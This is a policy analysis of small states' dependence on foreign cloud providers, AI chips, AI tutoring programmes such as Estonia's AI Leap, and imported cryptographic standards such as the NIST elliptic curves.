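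With an ordinary foreign cloud, the main legal worry is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails in a drug-trafficking investigation because they were stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must disclose data it holds or controls, wherever the data is stored. Investigators still need a warrant to read the contents of an account, and the provider can challenge the warrant in court. An American court, as well as an Irish one, could therefore order disclosure of the briefing paper that the official in Tallinn sent to a data centre in Ireland.

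Moving the machines to Estonia would give Estonian courts and inspectors direct access to them, and requests would no longer have to cross an undersea cable. But it would not remove the American court's power, which comes from its authority over the company. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. A cut cable could also still stop a local data centre if it has to contact the company's systems abroad to check log-ins.

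A local operator gives more protection from foreign courts. In France, S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software under French management. An American court would find it much harder to compel S3NS than Google. However, Thindberg points out that the software is still under American licence, so a trade dispute could interrupt its supply. A disconnected system, which runs in a secure building without any link to the supplier, would keep working for a time after that, but it would gradually become less safe as attackers found weaknesses that nobody repaired.

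A state that owns and runs its own machines also has time to respond to an export restriction, since chips that are already installed keep working. But it has to find the money and specialists whose scarcity led it to rent in the first place.

### Why a key protects a file better than a question to a model

Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number, called the key, and only someone with the key can unscramble it. Cloud companies usually hold the key for the customer, so they can hand over readable text if a court orders it. If a ministry keeps the key on its own equipment, the company can hand over only scrambled text. The file can stay scrambled for years, until the ministry needs it.

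A model running on ordinary chips cannot process encrypted text. It turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its parameters, billions of times over, and if the numbers were scrambled the result would be nonsense. So when the official asks for a summary, the key must decrypt her text for the second or two that the request takes, and during that time a readable copy sits in the memory of a machine that the company operates.

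Confidential computing narrows this gap by having the chip encrypt its own memory and shut out whoever runs the machine. Before the ministry releases its key, the chip sends a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and the ministry checks that it approved that program. The ministry then has to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American too, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections. Another technique, homomorphic encryption, allows calculation on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for a large model.

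### Statistics Norway and Google's keys

Statistics Norway decided in 2018 to move to the cloud and has since moved much of its data and production to Google's cloud servers in Finland. Google encrypts the stored data and manages the keys, so an American order could compel it to disclose readable records. Thindberg, who works for the agency, calls this the "cryptographic gap". The agency could partly close this gap by managing its own keys or using a European provider for its most sensitive data, but has so far chosen to do neither.

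The agency decided by estimating the risk. An order would cover particular people or organisations, not the whole dataset, and it replaces names and identity numbers with codes. Thindberg also writes that the CLOUD Act and section 702, an American foreign-surveillance law, require a concrete link to national security or terrorism, which statistical records are very unlikely to have.

That description is too narrow, at least for the CLOUD Act, which is also used in ordinary criminal investigations like the drug case that prompted it. The agency's conclusion may still be right, because an American investigator looking for a Norwegian's income would probably find it easier to ask the Norwegian authorities for help than to extract it from coded statistical files. But this reasoning works only for data that foreign investigators and spies have little reason to want, so a foreign ministry should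 reach the opposite decision about its diplomatic correspondence.

The agency also compared Google with realistic alternatives. Thindberg rates the risk of espionage as low in Google's cloud, medium with a wholly European provider and high on the agency's own servers. This is because Norwegian intelligence regards Russia, China and Iran as the main threats, and Google defends its systems better than a statistics office can. In effect, the agency accepts a small chance that an ally will read some records to reduce a larger chance that an adversary will steal them.

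Thindberg is less convincing on the risk of a forced shutdown, which he rates as low for all three options. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Microsoft disconnected the prosecutor's email, although it says it never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Thindberg argues that those sanctions named individuals, and that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did not touch cloud infrastructure. He adds that a customer can easily replace an AI model but not a whole production system. This is a good reason to think the agency survived the June order comfortably, but it also means that an order against cloud services, however unlikely, would do far more damage than the one against the models.

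Statistics Norway's main protection against such an order is its ability to leave Google. It avoids services that only Google offers, stores data in open formats and uses Kubernetes, a free program that runs software much the same way on any company's machines. Thindberg still rates the cost of leaving as medium, compared with high for the agency's old systems. He is defending his employer's choice, but acknowledges that readers who expect relations between Europe and the United States to worsen quickly should weigh the risks differently.

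### What "sovereign" products deliver

American companies have noticed that governments worry about these risks. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), examines what the largest suppliers sell under the name of sovereignty. It draws on public announcements and company documents to describe what the products promise and how the companies have arranged them, but it does not test any. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the researchers' institute, and one of the four authors advises Google. The brief's conclusions are nonetheless fairly critical of these donors.

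Nvidia sells complete computing centres that it calls AI factories, some of which take as little as 90 days to install. The brief identifies finished or planned AI factories in 25 countries as of June 2026, including Armenia and Ecuador, usually in partnership with a local telecoms company. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The buyer gets machines on its own soil under a local operator, and local developers who used to wait a long time for computing power may get it for the first time. But the buyer would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another maker's chips, so each purchase makes the next one from Nvidia more likely.

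Microsoft offers cloud services with several degrees of separation from the company. In its sovereign public cloud, Microsoft owns and runs everything, but customers can keep their encryption keys elsewhere. In France, a joint venture called Bleu will run Microsoft's technology under local control. A private version, mainly for defence and other critical work, can run disconnected. Microsoft has promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies, since there would otherwise be no such order to fight.

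Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from Amazon's other systems, and only EU residents operate it, so a fault in Virginia like the one in October 2025 should not spread to it. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, which gives customers weaker legal protection than a cloud that a European company controls.

OpenAI sells governments access to its models without ownership. Its programme for governments had 18 national initiatives by June 2026, some for schools and others for data centres that run the models locally. Partner countries can adapt the models to their languages and needs but cannot inspect or independently retrain them. OpenAI coordinates the programme with the US government, and according to the brief, partners could become bound to American interests if they have no other source of frontier models. Investment is also uncertain, as OpenAI has shelved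 its large data-centre project in Britain and distanced itself from another in Norway. A country the size of Estonia would be unwise to count on the company's plans if Britain could not hold it to them.

The brief concludes that these products shift dependence more often than they remove it. That is a fair criticism of calling them "sovereign", though perhaps less so of the products themselves. A health ministry that mainly fears disclosure benefits from holding its own encryption keys or using a local operator. One that mainly fears a shutdown gains very little from the keys, since the supplier can still close its account, and should pay for a disconnected system or for the ability to move its systems elsewhere.

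### Estonia's data embassy

In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of critical records and systems in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government, which it chose partly for its security and good connections, according to the internet-policy site CircleID. *Critical Digital Sovereignties* lists the population and land registers among the records. If an invader or a cyberattack destroyed the machines in Tallinn, Estonia could still prove who its citizens were and what land they owned.

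The main novelty was the legal arrangement. The Vienna Convention protects diplomatic premises, which do not include servers in a data centre, so Estonia and Luxembourg wrote a treaty that gives the servers comparable protection. Luxembourg guarantees security, continuous access and non-interference, while Estonia controls the encryption and decides who may log in. Monaco has since made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

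This arrangement is closer to shelter than any of the commercial products, because another state has promised to help when Estonia would need it. It doesn't quite fit the usual definition, in which help comes from a larger state or an organisation, because Luxembourg has about half of Estonia's population. Luxembourg can protect Estonia's data because it is far from Russia and because Estonia trusts it as a fellow member of the EU and NATO. Pedersen's version of the theory, in which a small state relies on both large protectors and partners nearer its own size, fits this case better than the original.

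In a 2023 study, Hardy, a researcher on digital government, applied shelter theory to Estonia's data embassy. He also examined e-Residency, which gives foreigners a digital identity so they can run an Estonian company online, and the development of cross-border public services. He concluded that Estonia has traditionally relied heavily on the EU and NATO for political shelter, and that the digital schemes might count as supplementary shelter, with varying effectiveness.

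The word "supplementary" seems right. The data embassy makes up for Estonia's small and exposed territory only by preserving records, and it could not defend the population. E-Residency brings in fees, taxes and new companies, a modest form of economic shelter. It may also give tens of thousands of foreigners a reason to care what happens to Estonia, though none of them has a duty to help.

The Tony Blair Institute wants governments to go further and build "digital embassies", from which a state could run live services or use AI during a crisis. Luxembourg could host such a system and promise not to interfere with it, but it could not guarantee that an American developer would keep supplying the model or that the United States would allow further chip deliveries.

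### Chips from the diffusion rule to November 2026

Every arrangement described so far needs advanced chips, and the United States claims control over their sale, even between other countries. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. The rule put 18 close partners in a top tier that could buy freely and limited most other countries to about 50,000 of the best chips of the day each over three years. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

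Norway, Denmark, Finland, Sweden, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand were in the top tier. Estonia, Iceland, Luxembourg, Malta and Singapore were not. Membership of NATO or the EU did not determine a country's tier. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top one, and the European Commission objected. The limit on chip purchases would hardly have affected Iceland, which could have bought about one chip for every eight inhabitants, but it could have held back Singapore's data-centre industry.

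The limits never took effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". After that, Norway's place in the top tier gave it little protection. Thindberg observes that the June 2026 order overrode the list of top-tier countries, but by then the Commerce Department had ignored the rule for a year.

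The administration turned from limiting exports to promoting them. It set up a programme through which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers whole packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. In November 2026 Commerce picked 33 of these consortia, which get priority when they apply for export licences (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

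A small state that buys such a package may get its chips sooner, but every layer comes from companies under one government. Faster licensing also does not guarantee continued supply. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had argued in June that the programme should serve American foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The programme's purpose matters especially to small states, because companies left to themselves will tend to go where there are more customers.

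Washington has also made individual bargains. In July 2026 it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. Announcing this, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the country's military support for the United States and its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure. The Emirates, with some 11 million people, count as a small state only under the higher population cut-offs, and few small states could offer as much. But shelter theory describes this kind of exchange, and the Emirates gained a published exemption for chips of a kind that no small state is known to have for frontier models.

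Singapore's position worsened on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because Commerce fears buyers there will pass them on to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. Suppliers worldwide now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, counted across linked data centres.

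| Country | Diffusion rule of January 2025, never enforced | Chip imports in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | No national limit | No licence for ordinary buyers |
| Estonia, Iceland, Luxembourg and Malta | National limit | No licence for ordinary buyers |
| Singapore | National limit | Licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is American |
| United Arab Emirates | National limit | No licence for the government and approved companies |

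Within days, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded that the country could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips and would act firmly against any that used the country to evade the controls, as Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The two governments also agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Wong was offering to let a foreign government help monitor machines on Singapore's territory, which in Krasner's terms is a concession of Westphalian sovereignty, and one that shelter theorists would expect a small state to make. At the start of December, it was still undecided whether Singapore would get an exemption in return.

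These events count against the prediction that small states do better through organisations, at least for chips. The diffusion rule divided the EU's members, and the Emirates got their exemption by dealing with Washington on their own. Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta can now import chips more freely than Singapore, but so can Iceland, which is outside the EU.

*Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a statement by Singapore's ministries that the controls include an exception for American-owned buyers. Amazon can bring new chips into its Singapore data centres without a licence if the suppliers report the shipments, while a Singaporean company that wants to build a national alternative has to wait for approval from the US Commerce Department. The rule therefore makes it easier for Singapore to host its data with companies covered by the CLOUD Act than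 with its own.

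## Societal shelter: schooling, language and expertise

Small states have traditionally imported knowledge by sending students abroad, translating books and copying their neighbours' institutions. Thorhallsson and Steinsson expect small states that cannot import knowledge to stagnate. An AI model can now explain organic chemistry or company law to a teenager on the Maltese island of Gozo who may have no specialist nearby to ask. Since 2025, Iceland, Estonia and Malta have each arranged for teachers, students or the whole population to use such models. Thorhallsson and Steinsson also warn that a provider of shelter may intrude on a small state's culture, and a model that helps teach its children could do so more easily than most imports.

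### Estonia's AI Leap

In the 1990s a programme called Tiger Leap put computers and the internet into every Estonian school. Its successor, AI Leap, began in 2025 with upper-secondary schools. In early 2024, 90 per cent of upper-secondary students had already used AI for learning, while ten months later 47 per cent of teachers had never used it at work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. The government could therefore influence which AI students used, but it had little influence over whether they used AI at all.

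The students' app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the education ministry, Estonian researchers and OpenAI adapted it together. Apolitical's *AI Leap* explains that ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay about Greek gods when a student requests one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, and the programme adjusts the app when it doesn't meet them. OpenAI may not train its models on students' conversations.

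Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), an EU summary of the original plan, gives September 2025 as the start date for students. But Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until an amendment that December, so students got access in late January 2026. The first year's budget was €4 million, or about €160 for each student and teacher, and the ministry and private backers each paid half. OpenAI describes its price only as "cost-effective". Neither Apolitical nor OpenAI's progress report of May 2026 explains what happens if one side ends the arrangement. Teachers have Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, so they would have a fallback, though from another American company.

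Of 156 upper-secondary schools, 154 joined, but students' interest was modest. TI-Hüpe (2026), a presentation by the head of the programme and listed under its Estonian name, reports that by May, 12,417 of the 19,674 invited students (63 per cent) had opened an account, against a target of 80 per cent. In a month, 5,705 students used the app, which is 29 per cent of those invited and 46 per cent of account holders. The target was 60 per cent of account holders. In a survey of 182 students, average satisfaction was 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Fewer than 2 per cent of account holders answered, so the score may not represent the rest.

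Some students complained that the app asks too many questions, or that ordinary ChatGPT is better. The first complaint may partly be a sign that the app works as intended, since it is designed to withhold quick answers. But students who dislike this can use ordinary ChatGPT instead, so Estonia's educational design reaches only those who choose it.

Schools also differed widely. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews with students and teachers at five schools. At some of these schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Teachers used AI more overall, and in the spring they estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week.

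In the 2026/27 school year, the programme is adding 38,000 students by expanding to vocational schools and new tenth-graders. It is also offering tools and training to up to 15,000 teachers of younger pupils. The programme expanded before anyone had published evidence that the app helps students learn.

Estonia is also preparing an AI training platform for adults. Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026) reports that in October the State Chancellery was looking for a partner to run it for three years. The platform is meant to reach at least 100,000 people, about 7 per cent of the population, through workshops, at least 50 trainers and 1,000 short practical lessons. The cost is low, at €100 a head, but there are no results to evaluate yet because the partnership was due to begin only at the end of 2026.

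### Iceland's teachers and Malta's free subscriptions

Iceland's AI pilot in schools is smaller than its publicity suggested. In November 2025 Anthropic announced what it called "one of the world's first comprehensive national AI education pilots", which would give hundreds of Icelandic teachers its Claude models for planning lessons and preparing materials (Euronews, 2025). The European teachers' union federation ETUCE found the announcement misleading. ETUCE's *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* describes a voluntary six-month experiment, from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 7 per cent of primary and secondary teachers. About 260 upper-secondary and vocational teachers received Claude, and about 300 teachers of younger pupils received Gemini.

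Iceland's education directorate said it would wait until after the pilot to decide whether schools should use such tools. Participants had to answer a short survey every few weeks, which can show whether teachers found AI useful but not what their pupils learned. The pilot was due to end two months before the June 2026 order, so the order should not have disrupted it.

Malta chose to offer AI training and tools widely. Under AI for All, which began in May 2026, people take a free online course developed by the University of Malta and then receive a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Thian, in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. The scheme is open to citizens and residents aged 14 or over, including citizens living abroad, according to NDTV's *Free ChatGPT Plus For Everyone*.

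In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that users pay nothing for the year, but does not disclose what the Maltese government pays, how OpenAI may use people's conversations or what happens after the free year. For the suppliers, the scheme works like a trial offer to an entire country. The first subscriptions will run out in spring 2027 at the earliest, and nobody can yet know how many people will then pay to continue, go back to a free version or expect the government to renew.

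Such offers can also put pressure on other governments. A month after Malta's announcement, the journalist Andrei Demenkov (2026) complained in *На месте Мальты должна была быть Эстония* ("Estonia should have been in Malta's place") that Estonia had led the internet revolution but was only watching others carry out the AI revolution.

| | Iceland's pilot | Estonia's AI Leap | Malta's AI for All |
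|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Anthropic and Google | OpenAI and Google | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| People | About 560 teachers | About 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in the first year | Everyone aged 14 or over who finishes the course |
| Duration | Six months | Three-year plan from 2025 | One free year per person |
| Price | Not in ETUCE's account | €4 million in the first year, half of it private | Not in OpenAI's announcement |
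| Data terms | Not in ETUCE's account | Students' conversations do not train OpenAI's models | Not in OpenAI's announcement |
| Exit terms | Fixed end, with no promise to continue | Not in Apolitical's account | Not in OpenAI's announcement |
| Evaluation | Regular surveys of teachers | Randomised trial, still under way | Not in OpenAI's announcement |

All three governments combined access with training, as the theory predicted for small states. But larger countries have made similar arrangements. Greece, Kazakhstan and the association of Italian universities all belong to OpenAI's education programme, and over 84,000 educators have completed AI training in Kazakhstan, which has some 20 million people, according to OpenAI (2026). Being small therefore cannot be the main reason for seeking this kind of help, though it made it easier for Estonia to include nearly every upper-secondary school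 in the first year.

### Evidence on learning

The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the Estonian app with more than 9,000 students. They combine standardised tests with records of students' conversations and track motivation and persistence. TI-Hüpe expects interim results during the 2026/27 school year and results on the app's impact in 2027/28.

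Experiments elsewhere suggest why a trial is necessary. Researchers at Bocconi University, working with OpenAI, gave some of more than 1,000 students access to ChatGPT for a university assignment. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* reports that those students handed in better work, but this doesn't show how much they learned from the model. In experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands that The Innovator describes from press reports, some pupils came to depend on a model so much that they did worse after losing it than classmates who had never had one. Such dependence would be more serious for a state that imports its models, because a foreign government could order them withdrawn from every school at once.

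Surveys give weaker evidence. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on AI in education and of the studies behind it, describes two. In the OECD's PISA tests, students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average. The OECD's education director warns that this does not prove chatbots were the cause, and weaker students may use them more. In a survey of 5,000 teenagers in ten European countries, including Estonia, 36 per cent said they let AI do their assignments when teachers gave no guidance, compared with 18 per cent when teachers gave some. If guidance causes even part of that difference, Estonia was probably right to train teachers several months before giving students the app.

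The OpenAI report warns that account numbers, usage and satisfaction do not show that anyone has learned. It advises governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. This is good advice, but Estonia's trial only partly follows it because OpenAI is a partner.

### A small language in a large model

A model learns a language from text, and there is much less text in Estonian, Icelandic or Maltese than in English. By November 2025 the Institute of the Estonian Language had collected 8.03 billion words, 54 per cent of its target (Aedmaa and Uiboaed 2025, *Advancing Language Resources*). Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at three tokens per word, the institute's collection would be less than 0.2 per cent of that.

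Models nevertheless write better Estonian than these proportions suggest, because much of what they learn from English text carries over. A model that can explain photosynthesis in English needs only the Estonian vocabulary and grammar to explain it in Estonian. Estonian idioms, legal terms and local history do not carry over, since few English texts contain them. Small languages can also cost more to use, because models usually break their words into more tokens than English words, and suppliers commonly charge by the token.

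Small states can help developers improve their models. In 2023 OpenAI and Iceland's government began working on GPT-4's Icelandic, with Icelandic volunteers correcting the model's answers. AI Leap works with Google, OpenAI and the language institute on Estonian, according to Eesti Elu, a newspaper for Estonians in Canada. Good text in a rare language is one of the few things a small state has that a developer may lack, so in Long's terms it is a source of intrinsic power. But a government can bargain with a given text only once, because the developer can keep a copy.

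It is hard to measure how well a model knows a small language. Narits describes the AI Barometer, in which users compare two models' answers, in *Help choose the best Estonian-speaking AI*. This method measures what Estonian speakers prefer, but they may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one. The Institute of the Estonian Language uses fixed tests instead, and its public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, covers six areas, including idioms, terminology, general knowledge and resistance to propaganda.

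A model's overall score on the leaderboard is the average of only the tests it has taken, so the ranking can mislead. Suppose one model scores 90 on four easy tests and 60 on two hard ones, for an average of 80. A second model scores 85 on the easy tests and skips the hard ones. It ranks higher, with 85, although it did worse on every test that both took. The institute publishes the number of tests behind each score, so buyers can exclude incomplete results.

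For the propaganda test, the institute asked models misleading questions in English, Estonian and Russian, and another AI system graded whether they pushed back. According to AI Directory's *Estonia benchmark ranks AI models resisting Russian propaganda*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.9 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88.9, and Google's Gemini models scored lower. Results also varied with the language of the question, so a model with a good average could still give poor answers in Russian. Many people in Estonia speak Russian as their first language, and they are the main audience for Russian propaganda.

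Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models, and a good score for an old version does not guarantee a good score for its replacement. The developer chooses the training text and decides which languages to check before release, and it could accept slightly worse Estonian in return for better programming. Estonian has little more than a million speakers, so the developer has only a weak commercial reason to avoid that trade-off. The institute's tests would at least detect the loss. A government could also write a minimum score into its contract, which would let it reject a worse version or pay less for it. Without such a clause, it can only complain, unless it runs its own model.

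### Foreign assumptions

An ethics team led from the University of Tartu identified 12 risks in Estonia's school programme. AI Leap commissioned the team's report and summarises it on its website. One risk is that the app will not draw enough on Estonia's curriculum and culture, which could threaten the language. Another is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The team stresses that these harms may never occur. It began work in January 2026, the month students first got the app, and finished at the end of June, too late to affect most of the first school year.

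No measurement yet shows that AI Leap has changed Estonian students' values. The language institute's propaganda test comes closest to measuring foreign influence, but it checks whether models repeat a hostile neighbour's claims, not whether they reflect the assumptions of the country that supplies them. To detect those assumptions, researchers could ask a model about welfare, religion or free speech and compare its answers with surveys of Estonians. It would be harder to show that students who use the model move towards the views in its answers.

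Societal shelter is meant to bring in some foreign influence, and Iceland's Nordic-style welfare system is not usually seen as value drift. With AI, the influence comes from fewer sources. Icelanders who study in Copenhagen, Edinburgh and Boston come home with different assumptions and can argue about them. If most students in a country consult the same two or three American models, they may all absorb the same mistakes. Estonia's app provides some protection because Estonians decided how it should teach, though not what the underlying model learned.

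### Knowing what to buy

A ministry that buys AI has to judge whether the product works in its language, whether the price is fair and how hard it would be to leave. A supplier can help with these questions but has an interest in the answers. *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2026), from Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll), concludes that public bodies must invest significantly more in knowledge and data quality and check whether a planned AI system makes economic sense. Other small states probably need this advice more than Estonia, whose administration is one of the most digital in Europe.

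Estonia has better means of judging than most, with an institute that tests models, an audit office that examines public AI projects and academics who have warned about dependence. In the presentation *AI Research and the Collaborative Path to Broad AI Adoption*, Kull (2026), a professor of AI at Tartu, recommends avoiding reliance on any single foreign platform and keeping control of sensitive data and essential work. *Estonia’s education system in the winds of technological and legal change* (Kikkas and Saadjärv, 2026) treats vendor lock-in as a long-term problem. The ethics team's 12 risks include price rises and service failures, but also the risk that an app built and hosted in Estonia would be worse and less secure than one on a foreign cloud.

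Estonia has few experts. The University of Tartu helped design the app, leads the trial of its effects and led the assessment of its risks. Different groups did each job, and the ethics team included outsiders, among them an official from the European Commission's AI Office. Still, a large country could more easily have given the three jobs to three universities. Stanford's part in the trial brings in outside expertise, which is itself societal shelter, but it would be worth more if OpenAI were not also a partner.

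Imported AI could ease or worsen the shortage. A researcher in Tartu can now use tools that no Estonian university could have built, and may have less reason to emigrate. But anyone who wants to train frontier models has to work where companies train them. If the best specialists leave, Estonia will have fewer people who can judge whether a contract is good. The programmes' published results do not measure this loss of talent, so it remains a fear. However, Iceland's emigration after 2008 shows how quickly people can leave a small country when the jobs are elsewhere.

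Estonia's adult platform will teach people to use AI, which is a different skill from judging it. A thousand short lessons may help an official write better prompts, but they will do little to prepare her to negotiate with OpenAI. In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), the computer engineer Maksim Jenihhin argues that technological independence is impossible without people who can create and manage the technology. Training them takes years, according to the article, and Malta's first free subscriptions will expire long before a pupil entering secondary school today becomes a highly qualified specialist.

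## Security standards and model testing taken from abroad

Small states rarely write their own encryption standards or test frontier models. Writing a standard takes specialists, and checking it takes other specialists, since designers tend to overlook their own mistakes. The US standards agency, NIST, spent eight years choosing its newest encryption methods and considered 82 proposals from 25 countries. Estonia has too few cryptographers to repeat that, and it would gain little by doing so, because its ministries exchange encrypted messages with browsers, banks and allies that use the American methods.

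A small state can import a technical standard, a test result or a legal rule, and each requires a different kind of trust. A technical standard is a published method, such as a way to encrypt a message. Anyone can keep using it whatever its author does later, but users have to trust that the author was competent and honest. A test result describes one version of one product, and its reliability is limited by the tester's access to that product. A legal rule obliges a company to do something, but it achieves little unless an authority can and will enforce it.

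### The seeds behind the American curves

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign documents. The most widely used of these curves have the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and everyone who uses a standard curve uses the same a and b. Their security relies on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. If an intelligence agency knew a shortcut that worked only for certain values of b, it could persuade the world to adopt one of those values and then read messages or forge signatures.

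NIST's method was meant to prevent this. Each of these curves came with a 20-byte number called a seed, and a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turned the seed into the number that fixes b. Nobody could pick a weak b and work backwards to a seed, but a dishonest author could try seeds until one produced a weak b. The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, which never explained how it had chosen them, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts.

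According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had scrambled joke sentences along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 reward for the sentences (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*), and volunteers tried to guess them.

In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude took less than half an hour to find how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the clock on several days in 1997 and 1998, so the seeds did not come from a joke. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, dates from 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he rewrote the procedure himself to check the claim.

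The discovery makes sabotage very unlikely because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it had only about a billion options. It could expect to find a weak curve among them only if roughly one curve in a billion was weak, and cryptographers would probably have noticed such a common flaw in 25 years of trying. Nobody knows, however, why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds that the procedure produces.

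### A generator with a hidden key

People had good reason to suspect the NIST curves, because the NSA had tampered with another standard. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points to Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever chose the points could keep a secret number linking them and, after seeing a short stretch of its output, use it to predict everything the generator produced next.

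Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007. News reports in September 2013 then revealed that the NSA was spending $250 million a year on a programme that aimed, among other things, to influence commercial encryption standards. According to *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), the reports gave Dual_EC as an example. NIST dropped the generator in 2014.

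A small state with two or three cryptographers could have avoided Dual_EC from 2007 onwards. The cryptographers could not have proved that the NSA held the secret number, but they would not have needed to, because the generator was slow and NIST offered better ones. The curves would have been harder to avoid because so many other systems used them.

France's security agency and Brainpool, a largely German working group, had also published curves, which *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) lists alongside the American ones. But the paper explains how any standard-setter could try different plausible-looking methods of generating curves until one produced a curve it could break. A small state that switched to French curves would mainly have replaced dependence on one larger power with dependence on another.

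Open competitions are a better safeguard, and small states can take part in them. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the cipher that the United States adopted in 2001 as its Advanced Encryption Standard. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the university in Leuven published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which broke a candidate in NIST's latest competition in about an hour on a single processor core. A few good researchers have given Belgium some influence over American cryptography, more than any small state has over frontier models.

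### Two warnings in one week

A large enough quantum computer would break elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has standardised replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all based on results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that takes "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, an easy method might typically take a million steps, a quasi-polynomial one a 1 followed by 30 zeros, and an exponential one a 1 followed by 301 zeros.

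Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. The cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard. They expect the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue moving to the new methods. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

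A small state could check much of this itself. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step, so a researcher in Tartu can rerun them. A good specialist would still have to confirm that the formal statements mean what Anthropic claims and judge how close the attack comes to the real standards. That is difficult, but one person can do it, or read what the review group wrote.

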